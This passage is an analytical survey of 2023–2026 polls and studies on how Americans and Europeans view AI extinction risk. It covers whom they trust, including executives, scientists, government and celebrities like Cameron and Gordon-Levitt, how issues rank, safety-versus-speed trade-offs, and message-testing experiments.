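Experience with AI does not seem to calm people's fear of extinction. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about it, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. These people rated their own knowledge, so some may know less than they think. Age may also explain part of the link, because young people use AI more. When YouGov asked about technology in general, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else (43% against 41%).

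### Outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries. On 18 September 2026, after a week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing unease in Britain, but unease about AI's impact includes much more than fear of extinction.

Politico polled 12,407 people in six countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. 72news.ru presented some of the results as the share of people who see such risks, with 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. These figures almost certainly show support for pausing AI development instead, because 48% of Americans told the pollsters they wanted a pause, while 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Readers who took the figures as a measure of belief would wrongly conclude that Britons are more afraid than Americans.

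In those four countries, support for a pause is within about three percentage points of the American level, so belief in the danger may be similar too, though people can also want a pause because they worry about jobs or deepfakes. The poll covered no Asian country, so it cannot show whether people in China, whose government would have to agree to any mutual slowdown, share the American fear.

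## Whom people trust: company leaders, scientists, film-makers and actors

Two polls in September 2026 found that about half of Americans think AI executives who warn of human extinction mean what they say, and that about three quarters have little or no trust in those executives. These findings are compatible, because people can trust someone's sincerity but not their judgement or conduct. Someone could think Dario Amodei believes his own warning but is mistaken, or think he is sincere and right but doubt that he will run his company responsibly or that he should control a superintelligence.

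### Believing the warning and distrusting the speaker

In Politico's September poll, half of Americans thought the executives believed their own warnings, while 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune. About a quarter chose neither answer. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the doubters "a loud minority" and concluded that the public was largely accepting what AI leaders said. The doubters are a minority, but his conclusion goes too far, because only half of respondents thought the executives were sincere, and people can think a speaker believes a warning without believing it themselves.

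Politico's respondents also had to pick one motive for the warnings, though the two answers overlap. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios in March that some executives say their warnings reflect genuine concern. That could be true even if the warnings help to raise money.

In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, which is more than the share who thought the executives were sincere. So at least roughly one American in eight sees that risk without being sure that the executives believe their own warnings.

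In a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% did not have much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The poll did not specify what people might trust the leaders to do. Most respondents were probably thinking about conduct, though some may have been thinking about honesty. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% had that concern and also distrusted the leaders of AI companies.

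People can have several reasons to believe a warning from someone they distrust. They expect a seller to exaggerate a product's merits, so they have less reason to doubt him when he says it is dangerous. This reasoning applies only to people who don't see the warning as advertising. Distrust may itself make others afraid, since a powerful machine is more frightening if the company building it seems careless. Some people never relied on executives, because news of the break-ins or their own experience of AI had already worried them.

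The warnings may also cause some of the distrust. Executives who say a technology could kill everyone but keep building it give people an obvious reason to distrust them.

A pollster could partly distinguish between these explanations by comparing each respondent's trust in AI leaders with their worry about human survival. If distrust increases fear, people with no trust in AI leaders should be the most worried. If people believe executives because the executives are speaking against their own interests, the most worried could be as trusting as anyone else. Quinnipiac's overall percentages fit either pattern.

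### What people expect of the companies

The polls mostly agree about the companies' conduct. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many doubted that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Since 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, many of the worried must have known about those calls and were worried anyway.

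People also suspect the companies' motives. In May, CBS News (2026) asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the reasons included gaining power and replacing human workers, while smaller majorities chose scientific and medical progress or making tasks easier. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of Americans thought organisations representing their interests were leading AI development, and 47% said such organisations were not.

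This distrust predates the warnings of 2026. In an August 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still slightly more than in 2023 and 2024. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it measures trust in OpenAI or Anthropic less directly than Quinnipiac's. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Young adults have also been more worried than older people about AI ending humanity. This is consistent with distrust feeding fear, but their age could explain both.

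Many people who distrust AI leaders are probably judging a type of person rather than individual executives. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, published a poll in January in which 26% had a favourable opinion of Sam Altman, 30% had an unfavourable one and 44% had no opinion. Only 18% had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, and 49% viewed him unfavourably. More people have probably formed a view of Altman since the summer's break-ins. But if nearly half of Americans had no opinion of the head of the best-known AI company, few can have been weighing the record of each executive who warned them.

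When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 61% chose some part of government and 28% chose the technology industry. The industry was the most popular single answer, but that ranking is a misleading measure of trust because the poll split government into three options: state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

### Does it help to name an executive?

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested whether naming well-known executives makes a warning more persuasive. Conservative and liberal men and women in its focus groups used dials to record their reactions to scripts about AI risk. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies building the technology, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports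 that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three names with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and the new script was much more persuasive.

These sessions can't isolate the effect of naming the executives, because Engagious removed them and added the incident at the same time, rewrote other parts of the script, and showed the new version in later sessions. Isolating it would require showing similar people the same script with and without the names. The July sessions do suggest that the authority of AI executives is not enough to convince conservatives.

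That is a little surprising, because Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than other Americans do. Gallup found that 35% of Republicans had this trust this year, down from 41%. But that trust may make an executive's warnings less alarming, if people assume he will prevent the catastrophe he describes. Conservatives might also see the three men as political opponents or think the danger far-fetched, and the focus groups cannot show which explanation is right.

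### Trust in scientists

Scientists have a much better reputation than AI executives. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, though only 28% had a great deal. The share with at least a fair amount was 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. In February, 72% of Americans trusted medical scientists at least moderately to act in the interests of people like them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), and 69% trusted vaccine scientists even after years of political attacks on them.

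Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio might be expected to benefit from this, but people think less well of AI scientists than of scientists in general. An earlier survey, from 2023–24, asked whether each group's findings bring benefits, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips* gave these shares of people who agreed:

| Who benefits from the findings | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
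|---|---|---|---|
| "People like me" | 60% | 44% | 35% |
| The country as a whole | 66% | 50% | 41% |

People also thought AI scientists were less likely to prevent fraud or take responsibility for their mistakes. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) investigated this difference in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, using a probability panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare perceptions of credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to society. AI scientists had the worst overall rating of the three groups, and doubts about their prudence accounted for the gap. Views of AI scientists were less politically divided than views of the other groups.

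A reputation for recklessness could make AI researchers' warnings more believable. If people already suspect that researchers are reckless, Jacob Coxon's account of his colleagues confirms their suspicion. The same reputation would make it harder for a researcher to reassure them. Yann LeCun might have more trouble persuading the public that AI is safe than Hinton has persuading it that AI is dangerous, even if people respect the two men equally.

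The phrase "AI scientist" also covers a university professor and someone training models at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The more trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent journalists, while one person in five trusted nobody. The Institute has an interest in the result because it campaigns for limits on AI and is itself a non-profit, but the preference for people outside the companies fits with Quinnipiac's finding about company leaders.

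Coxon and Evan Hubinger are harder to classify, because they are company scientists but not company leaders. The nearest evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026), which reported that Americans have much more confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. If people make the same distinction at Anthropic, Hubinger's warning should carry more weight than Amodei's. But company scientists, unlike health agency staff, can own shares in their employer, and the divide in public health may reflect opinions of the officials Donald Trump appointed.

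Respect for science does not predict how much someone worries about AI. For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how much they trust science, defer to scientists on public decisions and expect science to benefit society. AI seemed very or extremely risky for society to 53% of those with the least regard for science, 44% of the middle group and 48% of those with the highest regard. The groups differed much more over benefits. Among those with the least regard for science, 18% expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial to society and 50% supported AI research, compared with 37% and 75% of those with the highest regard.

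People who respect science are more hopeful about AI than other people and nearly as worried about it. Eom and colleagues asked about risk to society in general, which includes scams and lost jobs, so their figures may not apply to extinction. But respect for scientists would not settle what people think about extinction either, because Hinton and LeCun, who shared an award for research in the same field, disagree about it.

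Even when scientists mostly agree, the public may not follow them. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that about 88% of scientists in one American survey considered genetically modified food safe, while the share of Americans who thought so fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. The article attributes such gaps to whether people trust the institutions that develop and regulate a technology, since few can judge the research themselves. There was a similar gap over AI in 2023, when the public's median estimate of the risk was well above the researchers', so people cannot simply have been repeating what experts told them.

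### Trust in government

A government can act on the warnings or tell people to ignore them, and either response depends partly on whether people trust it. In September, 44% of Americans trusted information from federal agencies at least moderately, according to AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Since 2024, trust had risen from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fallen from 72% to 41% among Democrats, so much of it evidently depends on who is president.

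Conservatives are about as concerned as they were in 2023, even though Trump has called the danger a hoax, which should reassure Republicans more than Democrats. People can trust federal agencies for information without believing the president about superintelligence.

Many people want the government to do more about AI but doubt that it will do it well. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey in June and July, 68% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. In its spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third were unsure. Two thirds of Americans told CBS News in May that government policy would probably not or certainly not ensure the appropriate use of AI. Democrats and independents leaned toward this view, while Republicans were divided. An NBC News poll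 in March found that voters did not trust either party to deal with AI (The Washington Times, 2026).

People can want regulation and still expect it to disappoint. Some liberals in Engagious's focus groups worried that companies would ignore new rules or that officials would enforce them badly. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked the idea of more regulation, but were more receptive to specific measures. In its September poll, CBS News found that people tended to want companies and the government to manage AI together, and did not think companies would manage it responsibly alone. Since people distrust both, they may hope that each will monitor the other.

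### What film-makers and actors have claimed

Artists have no special knowledge of how AI behaves, and the best known of them admit it. But they have large audiences, and some of them created the images people think of when they hear about dangerous machines.

James Cameron directed *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military AI tries to wipe out humanity. In July 2023, he told CTV News that he shared the concern of leading AI researchers and considered "the weaponization of AI" the biggest danger. He expected something like a nuclear arms race, because each country would assume its rivals were building AI weapons. Computers might then fight a war too fast for people to intervene or de-escalate. According to BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying*, he also thought developers' aims would shape the technology, so that companies competing for market share were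 teaching AI greed and those working on defence were teaching it paranoia.

In August 2025, Cameron told Rolling Stone that an apocalypse like the one in his film was still a danger if countries put AI in their weapons systems, including nuclear ones. He feared that military decisions would have to come so quickly that only a superintelligence could make them. He also named superintelligence as one of three existential threats, along with nuclear weapons and damage to the natural world.

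Cameron's claim is narrower than Hubinger's. He described how a war between states could lead to catastrophe and gave no probability. Military specialists can assess much of this claim without deciding whether a superintelligence would have aims of its own, and people already know what a nuclear arms race looks like. The claim also fits public opinion better, since more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting alone.

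Since September 2024, Cameron has also been on the board of Stability AI, which makes software for generating images, video and audio. This is consistent with his warning, which was about weapons, and a board member of an AI company has a reason to play down fear of AI. But the position makes him less of an outsider than audiences might assume. He also distinguishes between uses of AI in film-making. In late 2025, he called it "horrifying" that a program could invent an actor and a performance from a written prompt, but he saw value in other creative uses and said he needed to cut the cost of his next films.

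Joseph Gordon-Levitt is more critical of the companies. In March 2026, the United Nations made him its first global advocate for "human-centric digital governance", a role meant to connect policy discussions with everyday experience (Combs, 2026, *UN appoints actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt to new AI and tech role*). The month before, he went to Washington to urge lawmakers to repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

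In an October interview with The New York Times, Gordon-Levitt said that the fear of extinction had "real validity", but that he was more worried about the decline of democracy and human empathy, and about companies that hope to take over the whole economy. He also said that developers were training models to win people's affection. "We shouldn't be scared of an AI," he said, but of the people building it, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*.

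He therefore accepts that extinction is possible but doesn't rank it first among his concerns. Like most of Quinnipiac's respondents, he distrusts the people who run AI companies. His view is close to Timnit Gebru's, except that she thinks AI systems are unreliable, while he takes the warnings about their power seriously.

Gordon-Levitt began the interview by telling people not to listen to an actor. He recommended *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the work of Bengio, and offered himself as a "shortcut" for anyone who didn't want to read them. That is a sensible role for a celebrity, and people can easily check his reliability by comparing what he says with what Russell and Bengio wrote. Both treat loss of control as a central danger, but someone who relied on Gordon-Levitt would rank the dangers differently from someone who read the originals.

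### The artists who signed in October 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories included Gordon-Levitt, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am. Pravda.ru's *Сверхразум под запретом*, a brief Russian entertainment report, quotes Gordon-Levitt as saying that nobody needed to build superintelligence before proving it safe and that commercial interests were driving the race.

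An artist's signature on the 2025 statement shows support for the ban but not necessarily the reason for it. The statement also warned of mass job losses and threats to national security, so a musician worried only about musicians' work could have signed in good faith. Unlike the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which was about the priority of one danger, the 2025 statement called for a policy. Signatures on it are therefore better evidence of what the artists want than of how likely they think extinction is.

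The artists' signatures are also weak evidence that the danger is real, because artists mostly know about it from the scientists who signed beside them. The signatures may still matter politically, since a film star can bring the petition to people who would never read one by computer scientists.

### What artists stand to gain or lose

Many artists have a financial interest in restraining AI companies. Developers have trained models on films, songs and books without paying for them, and the models now produce work that competes with the originals. AI was one of the concerns behind the 2023 writers' and actors' strikes. In January 2026, Gordon-Levitt was among 700 artists who backed a campaign against technology companies' use of copyrighted work without permission, according to Interia's *Aktor boi się rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji*. Tom's Guide's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt warns the real AI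 threat isn't killer robots* notes that he has told a UN audience that people should be paid for their intellectual property and their personal data, which would extend the benefit well beyond his own profession. He is also making a feature film about AI for Netflix, so public interest in the subject helps his work.

People in the film industry have different interests in AI, however. A star with money to invest can gain from tools that put an effects artist out of work. Gordon-Levitt founded the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025, and its signatories include Cate Blanchett, Margot Robbie, Octavia Spencer and Ben Affleck. Affleck sold his company InterPositive, which makes AI tools for film editing and effects, to Netflix for $587 million, according to Business Today's *'Batman' and 'Robin'* (2026). He does not worry about AI taking his job, though he wants suitable limits on its use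 in film.

An artist who wants royalties has a reason to call AI companies greedy but little reason to say that AI will kill everyone. Paying for training data would not make a superintelligence easier to control, and a licensing deal would be worth little if a government banned the models. The copyright dispute is therefore a better reason to question Gordon-Levitt's ranking of the companies' power above extinction than to question his statement that the fear of extinction is valid. He gains nothing obvious from that statement, and it draws some attention away from his main complaint.

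The same test gives a different result for executives, because both their warnings and their promises may serve their companies. Artists stand to gain mainly from criticizing the companies' conduct, and the public already agrees with them on that subject.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a full-length film about the warnings, premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas in March. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. His team spoke to about 140 people before he interviewed more than 40 experts, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, according to *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026), which the festival published. Musk and Zuckerberg declined to take part.

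The film presents both frightening and hopeful predictions. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, says that some of his friends who assess AI risk do not expect their children to reach high school. Other interviewees call this the best time in history to have a child. Altman, who was also expecting a baby, says that he is not scared. The audience has to judge the chief executive's sincerity from his manner and has little way to test his judgement. Roher ends up an "apocaloptimist", someone who takes the dangers seriously but thinks people can still influence how AI develops.

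Silverstein admired the film for its humour and intimacy. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* was more critical. The reviewer thought the film suitable for people who use chatbots occasionally and don't know why they are controversial, but found little new in it and wanted closer scrutiny of the industry. Emily Bender and Gebru both appear, but Gebru appears too briefly to develop her argument. Screen time matters for trust because viewers who have never heard of these people may take it as a sign of how much each one knows.

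It is unclear how many people have seen the film or whether it changed anyone's mind, and neither can be determined from reviews. A documentary about AI is likely to attract people who already care about the subject, so a survey of viewers leaving the cinema would exaggerate its influence. To measure that influence, researchers would need to interview people before they saw the film and again some weeks later, and compare them with similar people who had not seen it.

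### Whether fame or fiction changes minds

Some defenders of AI blame Hollywood for the public's fear. *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, an opinion column in TheBlaze, suggests that science fiction has primed people to expect the worst. This is plausible, but people rarely mention fiction themselves. When Fox News asked voters to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, 1% brought up science-fiction fears, while 10% said they were afraid or called AI dangerous (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). This is weak evidence against the idea, because people who absorbed a fear from films might not know where it came from.

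Participants in Engagious's August focus groups talked about films a lot. After hearing about Hugging Face, they mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. But the script had prompted the comparison by conceding that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Many participants probably used the films to make sense of a real event that had already alarmed them.

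Familiar films could also make a warning easier to dismiss. Before Engagious added the Hugging Face incident, participants tended to see the catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering. An extinction warning that reminds people of a film may seem vivid to some and childish to others. Cameron invited both reactions when he opened his 2023 remarks by joking that he had warned everyone in 1984.

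No experiment appears to have tested whether artists' extinction warnings persuade anyone. A direct test would be simple. Researchers would show people the same warning, choosing at random whether to attribute it to Cameron, Hinton, Altman or nobody, and then ask separately whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and how high a priority it should be. With the usual statistical standards and opinions divided about evenly, the number of people needed for each version is roughly

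n ≈ 4/d²

where d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points, they would need about 1,600 people for each version, far more than fit in a few focus groups. A difference of 2 points would take about 10,000. The larger number may be the realistic one, because Field found that even reading a passage on AI risk barely changed experts' views.

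Such a test would not measure how many people a famous person can reach, because everyone in it would read the warning. Outside a laboratory, most people never see what Hinton or Bengio writes. An actor who was no more convincing than a scientist could still have more influence by reaching people who had not thought about the question.

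## Whether belief becomes a priority

In The Argument's poll of May and June 2026, 27% of American voters thought AI likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. According to Jain, a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and included AI. They make up roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, while about one in eighteen of the other voters included AI. These estimates are rough because they rest on rounded percentages, but they suggest that believing AI will probably cause extinction does little to make it a top issue for a voter.

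In political science, an issue's salience is how high it ranks among the things a person cares or votes about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when an issue has low salience, officials and interest groups mostly settle policy without a popular mandate.

People give very different answers when they do not have to rank issues. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the Statement on AI Risk. Those voters did not have to choose AI over grocery prices, health care or another concern, as they would if asked to name their two top issues.

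A voter can reasonably think extinction is likely and still give it low priority. Some of the 27% may have been thinking of a time long after their own deaths. Others may think they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, compared the danger to *The Terminator* and told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

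Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The same poll offers some support for this view. In most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two most exposed to AI. Jain also said that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

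### Choosing between safety and speed

Americans choose caution over speed by large margins when pollsters ask them to pick between the two. The table combines results from The Straits Times, Quinnipiac University, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Politico poll described earlier. The last two Quinnipiac results come from an Arabic report by elbalad.news, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

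| Poll, September 2026 | Question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Is safe and responsible development more important, or staying ahead of other countries? | 73% | 23% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% | 13% |
| Politico | Should AI development pause or continue? | 48% | 31% |
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, or at the right pace or too slowly? | 64% | 35% |
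| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | Should companies stop or slow down, or keep their pace or speed up? | 77% | 19% |
| Quinnipiac | Should safety take priority over staying ahead? | 81% | not given |

Some of the differences come from people who had no opinion. Nearly a third of Reuters/Ipsos respondents didn't say whether a slowdown would be good or bad. Among those who did, 81% called it good. Quinnipiac's result is almost the same, with 80% of respondents who had an opinion wanting companies to stop or slow down. Politico's figure, also excluding people with no opinion, is lower at 61%, probably because a pause is a stronger measure than a slowdown. Quinnipiac offered both, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% wanted them to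 slow down. Some people who choose a pause over carrying on would evidently prefer something milder.

Voters were more evenly split in an earlier NBC News poll, from March, in which 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Support for caution should be higher than that, because someone can think the benefits are larger and still want companies to take more care.

Caution also has support in both parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Neither party has gained much from this concern so far. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job.

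### Questions without a price

These questions do not show how much people would give up for safety. The Reuters/Ipsos question sets "safe and responsible" development against staying ahead of the rest of the world, but respondents don't learn what they would lose by falling behind. Many people may not see a conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before staying ahead and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half of respondents held both views.

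While 86% of respondents support independent standards "even if it slows down AI development," 77% of the same sample wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, and would see a slowdown as an advantage. Only respondents who want AI to keep its pace or go faster would be accepting a drawback by supporting the standards.

In another survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, the polling firm Bryson Gillette described "superhuman" AI to 2,000 American adults and asked separately whether various outcomes were good reasons to build it or not to build it. Sixty-six percent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to build it, while 23% called it a bad reason. Sixty-seven percent called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to build it. Many people must have agreed with both, but the firm didn't ask them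 which mattered more.

Respondents also treated extinction much like the other dangers. The same share (66%) called extinction and AI becoming impossible to control good reasons not to build superhuman AI, and 65% said so of power concentrating in the hands of whoever creates it. If respondents had weighed the outcomes by how bad they would be, extinction should have come well ahead. They may have discounted it as unlikely, or ticked "good reason" beside anything that sounded bad. Among those who scored high on a quiz about what current AI can do, 79% called extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of those who scored low.

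Respondents to the same survey could support as many approaches as they liked, and many supported conflicting ones. Nearly three quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds backed an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. Among low scorers on the quiz, the pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development.

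To find out how much people value safety, a pollster would have to include a cost in the question. One method is to divide respondents into three random groups and ask each whether they would accept strict standards that lowered their household's income by a different amount, such as $100, $1,000 or $5,000 a year. The amount at which support falls to half would be roughly what the typical respondent is willing to pay. That estimate would probably still be too high, because people tend to be more generous in surveys than when they actually have to pay.

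### What people expect for their own jobs

Choosing safety over growth is also easy for people who do not expect to share in the growth. In March 2026, 70% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that advances in AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Only 7% expected more jobs. The youngest generation was the most pessimistic, at 81%, and blue-collar and white-collar workers were almost equally pessimistic.

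Far fewer feared for their own jobs. Among people in work, 30% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. People could be right to fear job losses in general but not their own, because the losses could fall mainly on others or on those who have not yet started work. Extinction would affect everyone, yet voters seem to see it as remote from their own lives too.

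Fear of losing a job is only a rough guide to what people expect to earn, since AI could also raise or lower the pay of those who keep their jobs. Still, most people expect fewer jobs, and most in the Economist/YouGov poll doubted that the public would gain economically. Many respondents therefore probably see a slowdown as protecting their living standards, though supporters of growth would call it a sacrifice. This means poll answers can't show how people would choose if they were convinced that AI would make them richer.

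In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll does not show which one they would drop. In a vote or a budget they would have to choose, and worries about work would then compete strongly with worries about extinction.

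### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested that competition directly on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by contacting a representative or signing a petition.

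The researchers used maximum difference scaling, which forces people to choose between messages. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where respondents call nearly everything important. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw every message three or four times on average. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores about zero, and one that they mostly pick as worst scores below zero.

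Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so the theme seemed to matter more than the exact words. Wording mattered a great deal for mental health, where one unpopular message pulled down the theme's average.

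Three of the four researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for measures against AI risk, including the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the warnings to fail. Their method only ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show how many people each would persuade, or whether any would get someone to sign a petition. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

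The researchers offer three psychological explanations for the poor result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own experience. Avoidance of death cannot be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill huge numbers of people, did better. Much of the public interest in AI's effect on children came from stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These stories are also about death, but they concern something that has happened to real families. Personal experience therefore looks like the best of the three explanations.

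Online searches show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the news about chatbots and suicide in late August 2025.

If people need a real case, the break-ins of 2026 should have helped. In Engagious' focus groups, the Hugging Face story persuaded conservatives, while the names of executives had not. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then turned to Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

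Participants in the July sessions also supported six measures to prevent an AI catastrophe, whether or not they worried about one. In the August version, these included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. An opposing script about AI's benefits did badly because many participants did not believe its claims about health, food and the economy. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

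### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

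This is good evidence against the idea that each reader has a fixed amount of worry to share out. It does not show whether a legislature has time for both subjects. Reading a few headlines also influences people much less than months of news coverage.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a longer, more demanding form of persuasion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience then asked questions.

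About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up one range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

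People who had known little about the subject changed most:

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine people in the first row changed their estimate, and all nine raised it. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely, the chance of that would have been (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Only two experts changed theirs, and both lowered it. Under the same assumption, the chance of that would have been 1 in 4, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

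The audience was very unlike the public. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing that AI could kill everyone, and half of them put the risk at about 50% or higher before Soares spoke, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. No comparison group heard a different talk, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of pressure to agree with a speaker on stage. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

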